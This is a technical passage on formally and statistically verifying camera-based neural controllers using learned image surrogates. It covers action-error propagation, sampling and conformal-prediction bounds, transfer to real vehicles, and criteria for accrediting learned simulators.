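Even a moderate *λ* may produce images that depend on one controller's peculiarities. Julian and colleagues used faint pixel changes to steer the taxiing aircraft off course. Training the decoder with the control-consistency loss uses the same kind of calculation to shift the command to the correct value, and it can do this by adding a faint pattern to the image without depicting the obstacle any more accurately.

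Such a pattern may stop working when engineers retrain the controller, for instance because the verifier has found a crash. The new network may not react to the faint pattern and may respond to the badly drawn obstacle instead. The action error measured with the old controller then can't be relied on for the new one, and engineers have to train and test the image model again. The problem is worse when engineers train the controller against the verifier's bounds, as Ma and colleagues did, because the controller changes at every update while the image model stays tuned to an earlier version of the controller.

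Testing the image model with controllers not used in its training would show how serious this is. Engineers could train several controllers for the same task from different random starting weights, use one in the loss, and measure the action error for each. If the error is small for all of them, the model has probably captured the image features that matter for the task. If it is small only for the controller in the loss, the model has overfitted to that controller.

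Akinwande and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting their world model to the images alone, but then nothing in the training corrects small visual errors that change the controller's command.

### Image, action and trajectory errors compared

Pixel error and action error ranked two of Geng and colleagues' image models in opposite orders on the MountainCar benchmark, where a car with a weak engine must get out of a valley. The model with the lower mean squared pixel error (0.0023, compared with 0.0029) had the higher action error (0.248, compared with 0.018). Commands in this benchmark range from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.248 is about an eighth of the full range.

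The equations of motion can be used to estimate how far errors of this size could move the car off its path. A command error *e* changes the car's speed by 0.001*e* at each step. If *e* stays at 0.248 for 20 steps, the car ends up 0.052 units from where it should be, on a track 1.8 units long. If *e* stays at 0.018, the car is off by 0.004 units. This estimate ignores the slope of the valley and the controller's later corrections, but it shows that the model with the better images could produce a much less accurate path.

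Geng and colleagues also compared real trajectories with those from a cGAN and from their deterministic model, trained with and without the control-consistency loss. They measured the discrepancy by summing the absolute differences in the state variables at each step and taking the largest sum over the run. The table gives the results, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | cGAN | Deterministic, without control loss | Deterministic, with control loss |
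|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.472 | 0.0116 | 0.0047 |
| MountainCar | 0.054 | 0.1019 | 0.0027 |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.0717 | 0.0618 |
| Braking | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Removing the latent variables alone reduces the discrepancy fivefold in Pendulum and by a third in the braking system, but almost doubles it in MountainCar. Geng and colleagues report a reduction of one to two orders of magnitude, which is true only of CartPole. Adding the control-consistency loss then reduces the discrepancy in all four benchmarks, by a factor of 38 in MountainCar but by only about an eighth in the braking system.

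The braking figures are small partly because the runs are short. Each run lasts ten steps of 0.02 seconds. A car travelling at 6.4 m/s moves only 1.3 m in that time, so even a poor image model has little time to send it off course. The totals also add metres to metres per second, so they cannot be read directly as a distance from the obstacle.

In the braking benchmark, the "real" camera image is the recorded image whose distance is closest to the car's current distance, rather than a newly rendered one. This further limits the comparison, which tests whether the decoder agrees with a collection of recorded images but not what happens when the light changes between two runs. The comparison also includes a small error from the gap between the recorded distance and the actual one.

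### How a small command error grows

A later version of the braking benchmark runs for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, long enough for the car to stop. The brake gain is 9 m/s², so a command error of *e* changes the deceleration by 9*e*. Suppose the controller's brake command is 0.0254 lower on real images than on generated ones at every step. This is an action error of the size found in this system, and is about 2.5 per cent of full braking.

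At each step, the real car loses 0.1 × 9 × 0.0254 = 0.0229 m/s less speed than the car in the surrogate system. If the commands are otherwise the same, the differences after *k* steps are

speed difference = 0.0229 k

distance difference = 0.1 × 0.0229 × k(k − 1)/2

After 20 steps, the real car is 0.46 m/s faster and 0.43 m closer to the obstacle than the car in the surrogate system. The specification requires the car to stop at most 3.5 m from the obstacle without hitting it, so the difference in position is about an eighth of the permitted range. With that difference, a car that stops 0.3 m short of the obstacle in the surrogate system would have hit it in reality.

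These numbers may be twice as large as they should be. The paper gives the range of the controller's output as 0 to 1 in one place and as −1 to 1 in another, with a conversion that halves any error. If the second range is correct and the action error refers to the raw output, the differences are 0.23 m/s and 0.22 m.

The final differences also depend on the error having the same sign at every step. If each step's error is independently and equally likely to be +0.0254 or −0.0254, the final differences have standard deviations of only 0.10 m/s and 0.11 m. The average absolute action error is the same in both cases, so a useful report would also give the average signed error, preferably for each part of the state space.

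The calculation so far leaves out feedback. Once the real car is closer to the obstacle than the surrogate car, its camera shows a larger obstacle, and a good controller brakes harder. If the command rises by 0.1 for every metre the car gets closer, the final differences fall to 0.25 m/s and 0.34 m. The correction is partial because the controller receives only the image, which shows distance but not speed. It cannot respond to the extra speed until that speed has brought the car closer.

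Feedback can also make the error grow faster. At very short distances, the obstacle may fill so much of the picture that the network mistakes it for dark road and lowers the command as the car approaches. If the command falls by 0.1 per metre, the same action error leads to differences of 0.72 m/s and 0.54 m. An image model with a small average action error could therefore be adequate in one part of the state space and misleading in another.

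In other systems, the physics amplifies the error even if every later command is reasonable. A pole that leans slightly too far to one side accelerates in that direction, so the controller has to push harder to bring it back than it would have a moment earlier. This may be why the cGAN's trajectory discrepancy was largest in CartPole.

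## Carrying the result over to a real camera

No formula gives a limit on how far a vehicle steered by a real camera can drift from one steered by generated images. To claim anything about the real vehicle, engineers have to take measurements and accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability. Researchers have applied two statistical tools to this problem. One replaces the grid of starting states with a random sample, which reduces the computation verification needs but does not test the generator. The other measures the difference between the real system and the surrogate.

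### Sampling the starting states

Ma and colleagues draw *N* starting states at random from the distribution they expect in use. They verify each one for *K* time steps and for every latent value in the box. If *V* of the *N* starts pass, then with confidence 1 − *δ*

share of safe starts ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

The subtraction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a share measured in a random sample is likely to be from the true share. Ma and colleagues use 2,000 starts and *δ* = 0.05, so they subtract √(3.69/4,000) = 0.030. If all 2,000 starts pass, at least 97 per cent of all starts are safe. If 1,800 pass, at least 87 per cent are.

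The inequality is conservative when nearly every start passes. If all 2,000 starts pass, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) = 0.15 per cent on the share of starts that would fail verification, so the same proofs support a pass rate of at least 99.85 per cent. Reducing the amount the inequality subtracts to 0.01 would take about 18,400 starts.

Ma and colleagues call the guarantee semi-probabilistic because it treats only the starting state as random. A start passes only if the vehicle stays safe under every sequence of latent values, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. The method also avoids the rapid growth of the grid. Their drone's state has seven numbers, three for position and four for orientation. Dividing each into 100 intervals would give 10¹⁴ cells, but the method still needs only 2,000 random starts.

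The guarantee for the real vehicle still depends on the coverage condition and on equations of motion that Ma and colleagues assume are exact. Verifying more starting states does not make either assumption more likely to hold.

The 3 per cent of starts that may be unsafe could all lie close together. If aircraft start up to 10 m either side of the centreline, those starts could form a strip 0.6 m wide along one edge of the runway. Far more than 3 per cent of real runs could then begin in the strip if the sample was uniform but aircraft usually enter the runway from that side.

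### Training the controller with the verifier's bounds

Ma and colleagues also use the verifier to make the controller safer. They begin with a controller that already performs well. For taxiing and lane following, it learned to imitate a hand-tuned feedback rule, and for the drone it learned by reinforcement. They then continue the training with the loss

L = λ₁ L_perf + λ₂ L_safety

L_safety = ( |σ_max| + |σ_min| ) / (K − 1)

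The first term preserves the controller's ordinary performance. In the second, *σ*_min and *σ*_max are the verifier's bounds on a safety score over the first *K* steps, such as the car's distance to the left or right of the lane's centre. If *K* is 11 and the bounds are −0.6 and 0.8 m, the safety loss is 0.14. Changing the controller so that the bounds become −0.3 and 0.4 m halves the loss. The bounds are differentiable with respect to the controller's weights, so the training program can work out which weights to change.

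Training concentrates on difficult starts. A queue stores those with the worst safety loss, and each batch mixes starts from the queue with new random ones. Gradually increasing the number of steps *K* from a small value makes training more stable.

In all four settings, the resulting controllers had higher guaranteed safety probabilities than those from three earlier safe-learning methods. Ma and colleagues describe the improvement as significant but show it only as curves, without a table of values. The controllers also performed well in ordinary runs. In the drone task, one of the earlier methods failed completely because it requires a proof over every possible 64×64-pixel image.

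Part of the improvement may come from controllers that are easier to analyse. If training makes a network's response smoother, the verifier's bounds become tighter and more starting states pass verification, even if the vehicle drives no better. Counting crashes in simulation before and after the safety training would help separate easier analysis from better driving.

The safety limits also extend beyond the generators' training data. A taxiing aircraft counts as safe up to 12.5 m from the centreline, but the training images cover only 10 m to either side, which is where Katz and colleagues placed the runway's edge. For lane following in CARLA, the limit is 1 m and the images cover 0.8 m. A run can therefore pass even if it enters the strip between the two distances, where the generator is extrapolating.

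Ma and colleagues repeated the taxiing analysis with a simplified diffusion model in place of the GAN. A small network first expands a short latent vector into a noisy image, and a second network predicts the noise and subtracts it in a single pass. This avoids the thousand random inputs and the dozens of passes that make a standard diffusion model hard to verify. The GAN still gave higher rewards and better safety bounds.

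### A model car in a model town

The third of the four settings includes a physical camera. The vehicle is an F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale racing car that follows lanes in a model town. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their CARLA generator on the 400 hand-labelled photographs to adapt it to the car's front camera.

The coverage test also used real photographs, but the guaranteed safety probability comes entirely from the surrogate system. To measure driving performance, Ma and colleagues ran 100 trajectories of 200 steps in each setting. The main text describes these trajectories as simulated and does not identify any as driven by the physical car.

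The experiment therefore shows that engineers can adapt a generator to a new camera with a few hundred photographs. It does not compare the surrogate's predicted path with the car's actual path.

The safety limit for the model car, 1 m as in CARLA, is also hard to interpret. If it is measured on the floor of the model town, it corresponds to 10 m on a real road, or nearly three lane widths. If it is a full-scale distance, the model car may move only 10 cm from the centre, and a 2 cm error in a hand-made label is a fifth of that.

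### Measuring the gap with conformal prediction

To find out how well the surrogate predicts the car's path, engineers can start both from the same state and record how far apart they get. Conformal prediction turns a set of such measurements into a guarantee about the next run. For a surrogate without latent variables, it works as follows:

1. Draw *k* starting states at random from the distribution expected in use.
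2. From each start, run the system once with the real camera and once with generated images.
3. For each pair of runs, record the largest deviation at any time step, δᵢ = max over t of ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖₁, where the norm adds up the differences in all state variables.
4. Sort the deviations from smallest to largest and take the one at rank r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Call it Δ.
5. Widen every reachable set of the surrogate system by Δ.

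The next real run stays within the widened sets with probability at least 1 − *α*, provided it comes from the same distribution as the others. Its deviation is then equally likely to take any of the *k* + 1 ranks among all the deviations. With 60 pairs of runs and *α* = 0.05, Δ is the 58th smallest deviation, or the third largest, so the probability that the next run's deviation exceeds Δ is at most 3/61, or 4.9 per cent.

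The argument does not depend on the size of the networks, because engineers only have to run the real controller, not analyse it. According to a note from the University of Florida, conformal prediction could therefore help verify systems with networks of any size, including large models that combine vision and language with robot actions. Engineers still need a separate proof for the surrogate system.

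A 95 per cent guarantee requires at least 19 pairs of runs, and with exactly 19, Δ is the largest deviation recorded. A 99 per cent guarantee requires at least 99 pairs, and a 99.9 per cent guarantee at least 999. The stated probability is an average over all the sets of runs that engineers might have collected. For a 95 per cent guarantee based on 60 pairs, about one set in twenty gives a Δ that covers less than 90 per cent of future runs.

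Unlike the proof over all latent values, this guarantee may not cover rare conditions. If the sun is low in 2 per cent of runs and the car leaves its widened sets in all of those runs, the 95 per cent guarantee can still be true.

On a real vehicle, the procedure requires a way to measure the state without the camera. The vehicle must also complete runs that might end in a crash, so it makes sense to start with a model car or a soft obstacle.

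A generator with latent variables complicates step 2 because it allows many surrogate runs from each start. Choosing the latent values at random can make Δ unnecessarily large. If the reachable sets cover every latent value in the box, engineers can instead measure the distance from the real run to these sets. That distance is zero whenever the real run stays inside the sets, even if the run differs greatly from a surrogate run with random latent values. The rank argument still works as long as engineers fix the sets before they collect the real runs.

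### Tests on simulated cameras

In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) applied this idea without an image generator. They trained small networks to imitate the camera and the image-based controller together, mapping the state directly to a command. They then verified the control loop with these networks in place and widened the result to cover the original controller.

They compared two ways of widening. The trajectory method follows the five steps above. The action method measures the largest difference between the two controllers' commands, adds it to the range of possible commands at every step, and recomputes the reachable sets. As a baseline, they also applied conformal prediction to the original system without a surrogate. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that each method identified, using several small networks per benchmark:

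| Benchmark | No surrogate | Trajectory method | Action method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 66% | 79% | 41% |
| MountainCar | 47% | 72% | 27% |
| CartPole | 67% | 75% | 72% |

At least 97.9 per cent of the cells that each method declared safe were safe, judging by ten simulations per cell. The action method identified fewer safe cells because it allows for the largest command error, in the worst direction, at every step. In real runs, errors partly cancel and the controller corrects some of them. The trajectory method measures the result after both effects.

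The action method is practical because engineers could collect its data by placing the vehicle at chosen states and taking photographs. But Geng and colleagues chose their states from runs of the surrogate, so the command error may be larger if the real vehicle drifts to other states.

With noise, the methods identified fewer of the safe cells, but their classifications of cells as safe were not much less reliable. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifted the pendulum's state before the program drew each image, the trajectory method identified 53 per cent of the safe cells instead of 79 per cent, and every cell it classified as safe was safe.

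Geng and colleagues state their theorem more strongly than the conformal argument supports. They claim that, with 95 per cent probability, the widened sets contain every run from the starting region, but that argument covers only one new run from a random start. With 60 pairs of runs, the two largest deviations normally already exceed Δ, so Δ cannot bound the deviation of every run. The widened sets may still contain every run if the original sets were loose enough, but the data do not guarantee it.

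The December 2025 version of the deterministic world-model paper brings the method back to generated images. Geng and colleagues ran three of their benchmarks with both the simulator's images and the model's, and calculated Δ for a 95 per cent guarantee. They then widened the final reachable set and checked whether it still lay inside the goal. The paper labels its verdicts inconsistently, but the results make sense if recall means the share of truly successful cells that the analysis proved successful.

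| Benchmark | Δ, cGAN | Δ, deterministic model | Recall before widening | Recall after widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The goals explain much of the difference. In CartPole, the pole must stay within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright. Widening the set by 0.093 radians on each side means the surrogate's pole must stay within 6.7 degrees. In MountainCar, the car must reach position 0.5, and widening raises this to 0.522 for the surrogate, which is only slightly harder.

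Adding up the differences in all the state variables widens the set more than necessary. Even if most of the deviation in CartPole comes from the cart's position, the analysis widens the angle by the full 0.093. A separate bound for each variable would avoid this, as long as the failure probabilities add up to no more than 5 per cent. Geng and colleagues also widened only the last set, which suits a goal that the system must reach at the end. To rule out a collision along the way, they would have to widen every set.

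A later version of the work omits the conformal step. In that version, Geng and colleagues write that their proofs apply only to the surrogate system, and they leave the transfer to the real system for future work.

### Different error bounds in different places

A single bound has to be wide enough for the states where the surrogate or the perception network is least accurate. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by Waite and colleagues, calculates separate bounds for different parts of the state space. These bounds apply to the error in the estimated state, so the analysis needs no image generator. The method starts from the errors the network makes, whereas a perception contract starts from those the controller can tolerate.

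Suppose a braking car's distance estimates are usually within 0.2 m when the obstacle is less than 10 m away, but only within 1 m at longer distances. With one bound for all distances, the analysis of a car 5 m from the obstacle has to allow estimates from 4 to 6 m. With separate bounds, the range is 4.8 to 5.2 m, so the analysis is more precise close to the obstacle, where the car has the least room to correct a mistake.

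Waite and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar, where it produced significantly smaller reachable sets than earlier methods that calculate a separate error bound for each time step. Each of those bounds has to cover all the states the car might be in at that time, and the camera's view may be easy in some of these states and difficult in others.

The division into regions affects the result. If there are too few regions, difficult views widen the bounds for easy ones, and if there are too many, some contain too little data, since even a 95 per cent bound needs at least 19 independent measurements. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search for the division that gives the tightest bounds. The algorithm repeatedly varies and combines candidate divisions and keeps the best.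 In two case studies, the results were less conservative than those of earlier methods. For the guarantee to hold, the search and the final calculation of the bounds should use separate data, because the errors used to choose the division will look smaller than new ones.

A bound on one estimate also has to hold at every step of a run. If a braking run lasts 238 steps and the whole run is allowed a 5 per cent probability of failure, dividing that probability equally allows each step 0.05/238, or 0.021 per cent. A conformal bound at that level needs at least 4,759 independent measurements. Measuring the largest error in each complete run avoids this division but loses some detail about where the errors occur.

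### When the dynamics are uncertain too

All the surrogate proofs so far assume that the equations of motion are correct. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, drop this assumption. They train a network to predict the next state, use conformal prediction to bound its error over a whole run, and check whether the widened predictions stay safe. They then combine this with the random sample of starting states:

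probability of a safe run ≥ ( V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

They calibrated the error bounds on 1,000 runs and checked safety on 2,000 others, with *α* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05. Even if every start passes the safety check, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 83 per cent. In CartPole, their controllers kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while controllers from earlier methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20.

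The formula assumes that the error bounds hold with 90 per cent probability from each start. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over all starts. The 10 per cent of runs that break the bounds could all begin from starts that passed, and then one has to subtract 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9. This makes almost no difference for a perfect score, but if the bracket equals 0.5, the result before the final factor falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

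The controllers in these experiments receive the state, not images. One could extend the method to vision by treating the camera, controller and vehicle as a single unknown system that turns one state into the next. The measured error would then include the effects of light and weather, but the analysis would no longer cover the controller's response to every image in a continuous set.

### New seasons, cameras and controllers

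Conformal prediction assumes that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same mix of conditions meet this assumption. Sixty runs on one sunny afternoon do not represent a year of driving, because they share the same light and road surface.

Suppose engineers calibrate Δ in summer, and 5 per cent of summer runs exceed it. In winter, low sun and wet roads raise the figure to 40 per cent. If a quarter of all runs take place in winter, the failure rate over the year is

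0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 40% = 13.75%

A new camera can have the same effect, since a different lens or exposure setting changes every image. A new controller can too, even with the same camera and generator, because it takes the vehicle to different states. Engineers who retrain a controller because its widened sets failed the safety check therefore have to collect new runs before using the guarantee again. The semi-probabilistic bound similarly requires that the starts used to test a controller did not influence its training.

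Engineers can check an old calibration with new test runs. If the true rate is still 5 per cent, the chance that four or more of 20 new runs exceed Δ is 1.6 per cent, so four would be a strong sign that something has changed. Fewer than four would not prove the calibration is still valid.

### Accrediting a learned simulator

A safety case for a real vehicle also has to persuade people outside the development team. According to Oefinger and colleagues, the established procedures for accepting simulators assume that engineers built the simulator from physics and can check it against independent measurements. These procedures include verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A), road-vehicle standards for scenario-based testing, and the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise without any part breaking. A 2024 white paper from an IEEE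 working group on autonomous driving mentions world models as an emerging technology but sets no criteria for accepting results obtained with them.

Oefinger and colleagues propose such criteria, mainly for video models that predict how a whole scene will react to a vehicle. They keep two principles from the older procedures, that a simulator has to be accurate enough for a declared purpose and that its developers have to state the conditions under which it works. The proposal has five levels, which a simulator has to meet in order. The last column of the table applies the levels to the generators that replace only a camera.

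| Level | What the simulator has to show | Camera surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | Its images look realistic and stable | Pixel scores and visual comparisons exist |
| L1, action-robust | Different commands lead to correspondingly different outcomes | Largely met, because known equations turn commands into motion |
| L2, envelope-declared | Its reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and it refuses other inputs | Developers know the range of states, but seldom the range of lighting and weather |
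| L3, failure-attributable | Engineers can tell its own errors from the controller's | Engineers can replay failures in the original simulator, but have little real failure data |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Success in the simulator predicts success in reality | The model-car experiment reports no such comparison |

Verdicts have no value as evidence at L0 and L1. They become valid within the declared limits at L2, but they count as evidence of real-world safety only at L4.

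To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving video models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips based on real driving recordings from nuScenes. Vista's videos were closer to real footage on the standard measure of video quality (151 against 159 for Epona, where lower is better). But Vista's videos showed the commanded manoeuvre, one of eight, in 33 per cent of clips, compared with 54 per cent for Epona's. Vista's average path error stayed below half a lane width for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. A model that produces better-looking video can therefore follow commands less well, though a test of only two models cannot show how often this happens.

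Camera surrogates are easier to check against reality than video models. A surrogate produces an image for a stated position, so engineers can drive to that position, take a photograph and compare the two. They can also check the equations of motion separately. A video model generates a future that nobody has recorded, so there is often nothing to compare it with.

L2 is the first serious obstacle, because unlabelled latent variables do not define a range of lighting or weather. Even if the model had a labelled variable, such as the sun's altitude, someone would have to build a detector that recognises rain or a dirty lens and withdraws the guarantee. Oefinger and colleagues suggest conformal prediction as a possible tool for this.

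L4 requires a measured correlation between simulated and real results. This correlation can be perfect even if every prediction is too favourable. Suppose the surrogate car always stops 1 m further from the obstacle than the real car does. The two sets of distances are then perfectly correlated, but the real car hits the obstacle whenever the surrogate car stops less than 1 m from it. Engineers who measure the deviations and widen the reachable sets by them would find this error.
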